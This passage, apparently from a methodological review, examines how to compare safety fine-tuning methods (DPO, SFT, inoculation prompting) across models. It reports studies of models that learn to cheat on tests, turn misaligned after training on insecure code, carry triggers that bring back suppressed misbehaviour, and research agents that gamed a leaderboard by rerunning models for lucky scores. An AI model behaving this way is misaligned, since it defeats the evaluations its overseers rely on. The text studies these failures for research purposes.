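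Some of the variation between models may come from how we express the effect. VanderWeele notes that effect modification can be present on one scale and absent on another. A method that halved the unsafe response rate of both Llama and Mistral would lower Llama's by 3 percentage points and Mistral's by 22.

König and colleagues claim that the causal assumptions hold by construction. That claim fits exact changes to a recipe better than it fits named methods such as DPO, because someone using DPO still has to choose the data, β and learning rate for each starting model.

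Researchers could use the same settings on every model, or they could apply the same rule to every model, such as searching for the best settings on each one. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a separate search for each of four model sizes, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Fixed settings and a fixed rule are both well-defined treatments, but they are different ones, and the choice between them could change which method wins.

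### Rankings that change with size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used fixed settings to compare eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The main test was the arithmetic dataset GSM8K, and the training problems came from the same collection. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the methods:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
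| Released model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

IPO and KTO are preference methods that use different losses from DPO. SGRPO and the other two methods are forms of reinforcement learning, but the other two did much worse than SGRPO on the two smallest models.

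SGRPO was best at 1.5B, but Li did not run it on the larger models. Among the other five methods, SFT ranked first and SimPO last at 1.5B, and these positions were reversed at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to scale.

The training also differed, since Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li repeated three of the methods with LoRA at 3B. SFT still came first and SimPO last, so LoRA alone doesn't explain the reversal.

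Much of SimPO's rise comes from the table's scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct only if it is in the expected format. The released 3B model scored 10.7% under this rule and 62.9% under a more flexible one, which is why it seems worse than the 1.5B model. Under the flexible rule, SimPO was fourth of the five methods at 7B, with 81.0%, and DPO was first, with 85.0%. SFT fell from first at 1.5B to last at 7B under both rules.

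SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B could also be luck. Li found that a bug had made the training code ignore the seed, so the repeats at 7B were exact copies. After fixing the bug, Li ran DPO on the 3B model with two seeds and got 16.5% and 12.4%.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, with five seeds for each. If we compared 19 equally good methods with DPO at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one false positive. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and required p < 0.05/19 = 0.0026.

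Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO (p = 0.013), which would have been significant without the correction. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion, and ORPO may well be a few points better than DPO on this task. The standard deviation between seeds was typically about 2 points, so with five seeds per method, a real difference would need to be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. Li's estimate of 1 point is far too optimistic. It is also unclear how independent the repeats were, because 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss for every seed.

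Li summarises the study by ranking the choices a developer makes by the size of their effects:

| Choice | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Model scale | 50 points |
| Training paradigm, meaning the broad type of training | 10 points |
| Training on newly generated answers or on a fixed dataset | 9 points |
| Loss function | 1 point |

The 50 points mostly reflect what the larger models could do before Li trained them. The released 7B model already scored 56 points higher than the released 0.5B model. This is useful only to developers who can still choose their starting model.

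The figure for the loss function looks too low. At 1.5B, the scores of DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other before Li fixed the seeds, but 3.2 points apart afterwards. The average scores of the 20 methods ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%. The loss may also matter more on larger models, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found a much wider gap between pairwise and pointwise methods at 8B than at 3B.

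These results come mostly from mathematics tests, with some from tests of general reasoning. Even among the mathematics tests, the rankings did not carry over from one to another. At 1.5B parameters, the best of five methods beat the worst by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH, a harder test, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Li did not measure harmful responses, so the study doesn't show which method makes a model safest, but it is a reason to check whether a safety ranking from a small model holds on a larger one.

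### Restoring safety on two models

Zhang and colleagues measured safety in copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that had been through harmful fine-tuning of six kinds. They compared DPO, ORPO and SFT as ways to make each copy safe again, using four kinds of adapter and 950 examples from a public safety dataset.

On Llama, DPO restored the most safety for four of the six kinds of damage, though it usually made the model worse at general tasks. Five of the six Gemma copies had stayed mostly safe. Most methods did little for these copies, and ORPO and two of the SFT methods made them less safe. On the one Gemma copy that had become very unsafe, DPO, ORPO and the same two SFT methods all helped somewhat. Gemma also kept its general abilities better than Llama did.

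Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO is the most effective method for restoring safety. This is a fair summary of the Llama results, but the Gemma evidence is weaker. Most Gemma copies had little harm left to remove, so even an excellent method could not have lowered their rates by much.

The Llama results also show that the best method depended on the model's earlier training, so the name "Llama 3.1" is too broad to identify the starting model. A developer who downloads a modified copy needs to consider its training history as well.

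The training settings could also have affected these rankings. Zhang and colleagues used one learning rate for the SFT methods and a lower one for DPO and ORPO, and did not adjust either rate for each model. In another experiment with a different safety dataset, LoRA lowered the average score of one copy of Llama on general tests from 77.5 to 55.8, while Gemma's scores stayed fairly stable. LoRA may damage Llama more easily than Gemma, or Llama may have needed gentler settings.

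### Interaction or unsuitable settings?

An invented example shows how a shared learning rate can create a false interaction. These are percentages of harmful responses:

| Learning rate | Method A, small model | Method B, small model | Method A, large model | Method B, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| High | 4 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

With a suitable learning rate for each model, A can reach 4% on both the small and the large model and B can reach 6% on both, so A is better by the same amount on each. At the medium rate, B is better on the small model and A is better on the large one. The ranking therefore changes with model size for a developer who will use the medium rate whatever the model, but not for one who can tune the rate.

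The best learning rate does sometimes differ this much between models or methods:

- In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the best rate for pretraining roughly halved as models grew from 50 million to 400 million parameters.
- In *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026), the best rate for fine-tuning was around 0.001 for some models and 0.00001 for another.
- *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares several kinds of LoRA. They reached similar accuracy after tuning, but one needed a rate more than ten times lower than ordinary LoRA.

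A shared learning rate can be fair. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The best rate for SFT with LoRA was about 0.001 at every size, and using it everywhere worked almost as well as tuning the rate for each case. But some models had less room for error. At 0.003, Llama 3.1 8B ended up worse than before training in all 16 runs. O'Neill and colleagues chose rates by how well the models predicted the target answers in held-out data, and the rate that produces the safest model could be different.

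These results cast doubt on parts of Li's ranking. Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method and model size, which is about a thirtieth of the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found for full SFT and a thousandth of the best rate for SFT with LoRA. At 7B, where Li used LoRA, SFT raised the score by only 0.6 points, perhaps because such a low rate hardly changed the model. But SFT with LoRA raised the 3B model's score by 7.4 points at the same rate, so the low rate may not be the whole explanation.

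Li also ran SimPO with β = 0.1, whereas the grid Ahrabian and colleagues took from earlier work started at 1.0. SimPO may therefore have done poorly on the small models because β was unsuitable.

To find out whether a method's effect really depends on the starting model, researchers should tune every method separately on every model, with the same tuning budget. If the best setting is at the edge of the range tested, they should extend it. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, for example, the smallest β tried scored best on one of the selection measures at all four model sizes, so a smaller value might have done better. Researchers should then retest the chosen versions with new seeds and prompts, in case they were chosen by luck.

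The interaction between best versions is then

[Y(a,best) - Y(b,best)] on one model - [Y(a,best) - Y(b,best)] on the other.

If this difference is close to zero but the methods ranked differently on the two models under shared settings, the settings caused the reversal. If it is clearly different from zero, the gap between the methods depends on the model, at least within the range of settings the researchers tried. The ranking reverses only if the two brackets have opposite signs.

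Tuning each method separately on each model takes more compute than most studies of large models have. A check that needs less compute is to run each method on each model at three learning rates, such as the usual rate, a third of it and three times it. If changing the rate moves a method's score by more than the gap between methods, a reversal in the methods' ranking between models at a single rate is weak evidence that their relative effects depend on the starting model.

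## Inoculation prompting: when the wording of a prompt is the version

Developers use inoculation prompting when their training data teach something useful together with something they don't want. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, train the model, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will keep the useful skill and show little of the unwanted trait. The setting that matters most is the wording of the instruction. Researchers can try three values of a learning rate and see how the result changes, but an instruction can be worded in countless ways.

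Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish." to the training examples, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they added "You always capitalize your responses." instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

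In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2 7B on programming solutions that cheat by returning the one value the visible test checks for. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model learned to cheat less and solved more problems correctly than when trained without the instruction.

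### Why asking for bad behaviour can prevent it

In the explanation Tan and colleagues suggest, training changes a model most when the model would have been unlikely to give the target answer. A model that wouldn't normally cheat has to change a lot to fit examples of cheating, and such changes tend to generalise, so it starts cheating elsewhere too. If an instruction already asks for cheating, the cheating answer is no longer unlikely, so training changes the model less. The model may also learn to cheat only when the instruction is present. Either way, it cheats less when the instruction is removed.

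Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. Let T be how strongly a model shows the trait, and T* the level in the training data. They assume that training brings the model to T* when the instruction is present. Then

T(trained, no instruction) - T(untrained, no instruction) = k × [T* - T(untrained, with instruction)],

where k is the share of the change that carries over once the instruction is gone.

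In an invented example, the data show the trait 90% of the time, the untrained model shows it 5% of the time, and k is 0.8. A wording that makes the untrained model show the trait 80% of the time leaves only 10 points to learn. Eight of them carry over, so the trained model shows the trait 13% of the time. A wording that elicits the trait only 20% of the time leaves 70 points, of which 56 carry over, so the final rate is 61%.

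An instruction can also work by making k small. Suppose an irrelevant sentence doesn't initially elicit the trait, but the model learns to show the trait only when that sentence is present. With k = 0.1, the final rate is 13.5%, almost the same as for the wording that elicits the trait strongly. The sentence has become a trigger, and using it in training may suppress useful skills in the same way.

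### Results by wording

Both groups found that small changes in wording could matter a great deal:

| Training data | Model | Worked well | Worked much less well or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | "You are malicious." | "You are evil." |
| Insecure code after a secret trigger, secure code otherwise | GPT-4.1 | "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but only when the prompt contains an unusual token | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." |
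| Numbers written by a model told to love owls | GPT-4.1 | An instruction to hate owls | An instruction to love birds |
| Maths answers that agree with the user | Gemma 2B | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | "Respond as if the above solution is correct." |
| Toxic replies from Reddit | Qwen2 7B | An instruction to be very mean and disrespectful | An instruction to write something that an automatic moderation tool would flag |

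The first three rows come from Tan and colleagues and the others from Wichers and colleagues. In the first two rows, the unwanted trait is *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on insecure code may express hostility to humans. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." almost eliminated this after training on ordinary insecure code, but did little when the bad behaviour depended on a trigger. The effect of a wording therefore also depends on the data.

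The prompts failed in different ways. In the sycophancy experiment, instructions to praise the user left the model at least as likely to agree with wrong answers as before, but they reduced how much it praised people, so they had inoculated it against a different trait. Wichers and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Telling the model that such reviews have higher ratings worked better than telling it to give them higher ratings.

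Later studies found more variation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to a test question. With the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", models from four of ten training runs never gave that name and models from three gave it at most 1% of the time, but one run failed to suppress the persona. When the instruction was instead to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, every run suppressed the persona.

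Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven of the 2025 experiments, mostly on weaker models. On insecure code, an instruction describing the insecure code worked, but one describing general misalignment didn't. Tan and colleagues had found that a general misalignment instruction worked very well on GPT-4.1. Riché and Warncke used only one seed per result, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

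Versions of inoculation prompting can also differ in their training procedure. The 2025 experiments by Tan and Wichers used only supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. In a November 2025 study of misalignment arising from reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment. In that setting the model presumably reasons before answering and learns from its own responses, which it wrote with the inoculation instruction present. The instruction may therefore explain bad behaviour in those responses better than it would in responses someone else wrote, so a wording that fails in supervised fine-tuning might still succeed in reinforcement learning.

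### Why an average over wordings is hard to define

"The effect of inoculation prompting" could mean the average effect over wordings, but that average depends on a version distribution, and wordings have no natural one. Four of the five wordings that Wichers and colleagues tried on the Reddit data reduced toxicity. If they had added five paraphrases of the one that failed, the method would have looked much worse on average, even though the effect of each original wording would be the same.

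A developer could instead choose the wording by a selection rule. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and using the one that elicits the unwanted behaviour most strongly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a similar search, made because the original instructions often failed to elicit misalignment, perhaps because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rephrasings of one instruction and kept the best, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." A result obtained this way measures inoculation prompting combined with a search for a good wording, and a developer who writes only one instruction might do worse.

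A training run that mixes many wordings is a version of its own, and it doesn't give the average of the others either. Riché and Warncke replaced a fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings, so the model saw a different one in almost every example. In some experiments this restored the useful trait and kept the unwanted one low, but on insecure code it removed the protection against emergent misalignment altogether. A commenter on their post suggested a direct comparison: train ten models with one wording each, and another with all ten wordings in random order.

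### Inoculated traits can return

The result also depends on the prompt used in testing. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5 7B with "You are a malicious, evil assistant." while training it on five harmful datasets. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time when the training instruction was restored.

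Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models not only when they requested malicious behaviour but also with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In the Hitler experiment, "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought back the persona in up to 90% of responses for some seeds and in none for others. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar variation between seeds in a related method that uses an invented token. Even prompts that negated the original instruction often brought the bad behaviour back.

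Training a model on its own responses can reduce the misalignment that remains with inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation instruction that asked for false answers. When they tested the model with the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and about 22% if another model had. Harmless prompts that resembled the instruction caused no misalignment when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers.

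Researchers who claim that a wording "works" therefore have to name the test prompt, just as they have to name the judge when they report a harmful-response rate. A wording that gives the lowest rate with no prompt could do worse than another when users write their own prompts.

### Can elicitation strength replace the list of wordings?

We may be able to avoid averaging over wordings by measuring something they have in common. Write e(s) for how strongly wording s elicits the trait from the untrained model. If nothing else about the wording affects the outcome, then

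E[Y(a,s)] = h(e(s)),

where h is the same function for every wording. This applies treatment-variation irrelevance, in terms of average outcomes, only to wordings that elicit the trait equally strongly. Researchers could then report the curve h instead of an average. Developers with a new instruction could measure its elicitation strength without any training and read the expected result off the curve, with no need to know which wordings other people use.

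Wichers and colleagues' formula predicts that the curve is a straight line with slope -k, as long as k is the same for every wording. They tested the relationship by correlating elicitation strength with how well each wording worked:

| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
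| Relying on mentions of ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | Qwen2 7B | 0.69 |

In a straight-line fit, elicitation strength accounts for about 80% of the variation between wordings in the ambiance experiment, but only a third in the cheating and sycophancy experiments. These shares are the squared correlations.

These figures are also uncertain because each comes from a small number of wordings. If the correlation of 0.69 for the Reddit data was calculated from all nine listed training instructions, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.93. The calculations include neutral and unrelated instructions, so part of each correlation may only reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant ones. A developer choosing among relevant wordings needs to know whether elicitation ranks those correctly.

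In some cases, the amount of bad behavior an instruction elicited before training clearly failed to predict how well it would inoculate the model. In the cheating experiment on Qwen2 7B, none of the instructions elicited any cheating before training, yet some inoculated the model much better than others. Wichers and colleagues think this is because the model had never learned to follow instructions. On Mixtral, an example of a cheating solution elicited no cheating but inoculated the model well. In the sycophancy experiment, three instructions elicited a lot of sycophancy but didn't work very well, although every instruction that elicited no more than the baseline failed.

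A wording can also elicit too much. Riché and Warncke point out that if an instruction asks for exactly what the training data show, the model has nothing left to learn, so it doesn't learn the useful skill either. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, empathetic answers with an instruction to be playful. The model didn't become playful, but it also failed to learn empathy, probably because playful answers already tend to be somewhat empathetic. So researchers would need a curve for the useful trait as well as one for the unwanted trait.

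### Text as a treatment

Social scientists face the same problem when they study how a feature of a text affects its readers. Feder and colleagues give the example of whether second-person pronouns make readers more likely to report a post as offensive. Many different posts contain the word "you", and those posts may also be less polite. To attribute the effect to the pronouns, researchers have to account for politeness and anything else in the text that is associated with the pronouns and affects readers.

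Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, define the effect of a feature by rewriting the text. If W is a post and g(W) is the same post rewritten to sound angrier, the effect of the rewrite is

E[Y(g(W))] - E[Y(W)].

This is the effect of anger only if the rewrite changes nothing else. They acknowledge that a language model asked to change one aspect of a text may change others, and recommend checking its rewrites.

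For inoculation prompting, the feature is elicitation strength. Other features, such as length, tone or how precisely the wording describes the behaviour, must either have no effect on the outcome or be unrelated to elicitation strength. In the second case, the curve can still be right on average but will be wrong for many individual wordings.

Randomly assigning wordings to training runs would show what each wording does, but it might not show which feature of the wording is responsible. If the wordings that elicit the trait most strongly were also the most specific, we couldn't tell whether the effect came from how strongly they elicit the trait or from how specific they are.

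### Do the control prompts meet the condition?

In both 2025 papers, the results depended on the content of the added text, not just its presence. Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code with a placebo instruction that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code. It didn't prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a meaningless token. Wichers and colleagues tested instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#", which worked much less well than instructions to cheat.

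Riché and Warncke, by contrast, found that training models with irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise," suppressed some traits in five of their seven setups, sometimes as much as real inoculation instructions did. They had confirmed beforehand that these sentences didn't elicit the traits. In the Spanish and capitals setup, the sentences had the opposite effect, and the results on programming problems were inconclusive.

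In the formula, k can be well below 1 and can vary between wordings. Wichers and colleagues had estimated k in 32 comparisons on GPT-4.1 mini and found it consistently close to 1. But their wordings differed only in the adjectives describing the response, so the estimate may not hold for instructions that differ more.

Irrelevant sentences can't show whether two relevant wordings with the same elicitation strength have the same effect. Testing that requires pairs of wordings that have the same elicitation strength but differ in other ways. Wichers and colleagues found instructions that elicited sycophancy at similar rates but performed very differently in training, so the condition fails at least in that experiment.

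There is still good evidence that elicitation has an effect of its own. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer in German after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice." as the inoculation instruction, and it still answered in Spanish after "You are Bob." When the instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." instead, it answered in German after "You are Bob." When they skipped the first stage, "You are Alice." didn't work either. The wording of "You are Alice." was the same with and without the first stage, so its length and tone can't explain the difference. However, skipping the first stage also changed the starting model. In a similar experiment with capital letters, "You are Alice." had a weaker effect than a direct instruction.

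A developer can therefore use elicitation strength to decide which wordings to try first, but not to predict how well each will work. To find that out, they have to train with several wordings, and with an irrelevant sentence for comparison, then measure both the useful skill and the unwanted trait.

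## Pooling 1,601 safety fine-tunes proposed by AI researchers

Training with many versions of a method takes more time than most research teams have, but AI agents can now do much of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that proposed 1,601 ways of fine-tuning small models to make them safer. Despite its size, this collection is not ideal for comparing training methods, because the agents mostly used different methods for different safety problems and chose each new version after seeing how earlier ones had scored.

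### How the agents searched

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Teams of five worked on one alignment failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the team's leaderboard, write a proposal, and train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result for the team to see. The agents could not train on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

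Chen and colleagues studied ten failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Each failure had its own target model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and its own three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

(score after training - score before) / (1 - score before).

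On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so a score of 0.79 would close half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if the model fails to improve on even one. The best sycophancy proposal closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but only 26.4% overall, because it did badly on the third.

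Chen and colleagues disqualified proposals that clearly damaged general capabilities, though a drop of 10 points could pass this check. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten winning proposals, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

For each failure, the top proposal closed between 26% and 96% of the gap and also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading proposal with the best held-out score for each failure and tested it further. These proposals still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the untrained model for almost every failure under Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and a judge model rates the worst of it.

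### What the agents proposed

Chen and colleagues call each proposal a method, but each one fixes the data and settings, so it is a version of a broader method such as SFT. An earlier edition of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), sorts the proposals by their main training method. In that breakdown, 901 proposals used SFT (56%), 448 used preference optimisation (28%) and 220 used self-distillation (14%). Self-distillation trains a model to match its own answers from a more favourable situation, such as one without pressure from the user. Another 30 proposals merged models, and only two used reinforcement learning.

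| Failure | Target model | Proposals | Main training methods | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | Preference 100% | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 162 | SFT 90% | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 149 | SFT 94% | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 150 | SFT 59%, preference 38% | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 169 | Preference 61%, SFT 34% | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 209 | SFT 96% | 57% |
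| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 125 | Preference 95% | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | SFT 88% | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 177 | SFT 51%, preference 45% | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 216 | Self-distillation 98% | 26% |

For seven of the ten failures, at least 88% of the proposals used the same method. Chen and colleagues think the agents were following whichever approach dominates the literature on each failure.

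The same label can also cover very different training. The median proposal used about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for hallucination. Across all failures, 63% of proposals added something to preserve general abilities, and 24% edited or steered the model's internal activations.

### Is SFT better than preference optimisation?

Chen and colleagues don't use the whole collection to rank preference optimisation against SFT. The best scores average 66% for the three failures where most proposals used preference optimisation, and 61% for the six where most used SFT. Without reward hacking, the first average drops to about 50%. A ranking based on these averages would depend on which failures happen to be in each group. Also, closing 40% of the gap in hallucination isn't the same achievement as closing 40% of the gap in power seeking.

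An invented example shows how misleading a raw comparison can be:

| | SFT runs | Average score with SFT | Preference runs | Average score with preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failure | 10 | 80% | 90 | 70% |
| Hard failure | 90 | 30% | 10 | 20% |
| All runs | 100 | 35% | 100 | 65% |

SFT is 10 points better on each failure but 30 points worse overall, because the agents mostly used it on the hard failure. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The failure influences both the choice of method and the score, as disease severity did when the better surgeon got the harder cases. Adjusting for the failure, as we did for severity, gives the correct difference of 10 points in SFT's favor.

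But if the agents had never tried SFT on the easy failure or preference optimisation on the hard one, the averages would be 30% for SFT and 70% for preference optimisation. We could not tell from the data that SFT was better on both failures.

The real collection is close to this situation. All 44 proposals for reward hacking used preference optimisation, so there is no SFT score to compare them with. Statistical software may not warn about the missing comparison. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, imagines a prenatal programme that only specialist hospitals adopt, where it has no effect. A regression that adjusts for the type of hospital returns an effect of zero, and a careless reader would conclude that the programme doesn't work anywhere, although no one has tried it in the other hospitals.

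A regression on the 1,601 proposals would have a similar problem. When it adjusts for the failure, an ordinary regression gives each failure a weight of

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs with each method. By a rough calculation from the shares in the table, social bias, concealing uncertainty and jailbreaks would get at least two-thirds of the total weight, although they account for only 31% of the proposals. The result would look like an average over ten failures but would mostly describe three.

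Even those three don't allow a clean comparison. For concealing uncertainty and jailbreaks, the agents began with SFT and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better. The preference proposals therefore came from agents that had already learned from dozens of attempts. Timing also mattered elsewhere in the study. More complex proposals tended to score higher, but this correlation weakened or reversed among proposals from the same stage of a search.

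That leaves social bias, with roughly 57 SFT and 103 preference proposals, all for one model and from one team of agents. Carefully comparing them could be worthwhile, but it would provide little evidence about the other nine failures.

We can't learn anything useful about reinforcement learning from the collection. Few of the fine-tunes use it, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of one GPU for about 30 minutes. A model has to generate its own responses during reinforcement learning, which leaves time for few updates. Even if the agents had tried it a thousand times under this limit, we still wouldn't know how well it works for a laboratory that can train for a week.

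### Proposals that build on earlier scores

Unlike 150 settings tried at random, the agents' proposals are not independent draws from the same distribution, because the agents read the leaderboard and extended whatever had done well.

Suppose SFT and preference optimisation are equally good, but the first preference run happens to score 55% and the first SFT run 45%. The agents might then spend most of their time refining preference optimisation, and end up with many good preference versions and a few crude SFT ones. That one lucky result would have led to a large gap in average scores, and a statistical test that treated the runs as independent would show a highly significant difference.

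The agents do narrow their search in this way. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams started with more varied proposals than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. Later in the search, almost all proposals came from one family of techniques.

The average score over all proposals therefore has no simple meaning. The scores themselves affect which versions it includes and how often each occurs. The formula for the expected best of n tries also doesn't apply, because it assumes random draws.

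### Why the best score is too high

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning score is "biased upwards", because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 versions truly closed 60% of the gap, and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, we would expect the highest score to be about 68%. The bias is usually smaller if some versions really are better than others, because part of the winner's lead is then real.

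This is the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines one form of it as the gap between the selected treatment's estimate and its true mean. In practice it can be much smaller than the theory allows. For automated searches for machine learning models on 58 datasets, *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that would have been chosen using separate validation data. The difference averaged 0.11 percentage points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80, about a fifth of a theoretical upper bound. The scores in the agents' study are probably noisier, because the benchmarks average only around 200 examples each.

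Noise can also lead the researchers to choose the wrong version. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), agents that picked the run with the best validation score reached an average percentile of 64.2 on the real test. The best run in the same pool would have reached 71.0, though that figure is probably a little too high because it is a maximum.

A long search can also gradually fit the questions in a benchmark. *AIRA_2* (2026) warns that this inevitably happens when agents use the same validation set both to guide their search and to make the final choice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) is more reassuring. Bertran, Roth and Wu let agents search using only validation scores, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent largely matched the original performance,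 so the gains were mostly real. But when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those false gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them.

Chen and colleagues' agents saw scores but never test examples, so they were closer to the first case.

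### Reruns and fresh tests

As with the winner of a DPO grid, researchers can check for luck by retraining the winning version with a new seed and testing it on new questions. The new score is unbiased as long as nobody used it to choose the version. Someone who plans to use the trained model itself needs only new questions, but someone who wants to train another model the same way also needs new seeds.

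The new score has to replace the old one, because keeping the higher of the two makes the bias worse. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

If there is no budget for reruns, a statistical correction can help. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes one that, unlike most simple corrections, allows any dependence between the candidates.

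Petri gave the winning proposals a fresh test, and Chen and colleagues also used it on some lower-ranked proposals. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Proposal near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Proposal near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Both winners are much safer than the untrained models, so the main result holds. But they hardly differ from proposals in the middle of the leaderboard. One reason may be that luck raised the top scores. Chen and colleagues suggest others, such as limits on what the benchmarks can measure or on how safe such small models can become with half an hour of training. They tested only four proposals for each failure, too few to decide between these explanations.

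Testing on new questions from the same benchmark can only correct for luck. When a team of agents tried to improve scores on a single prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and -11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it did worse than the untrained model. New questions from the first benchmark would probably have confirmed the 70.9%, and only a different benchmark could show how narrow the improvement was.

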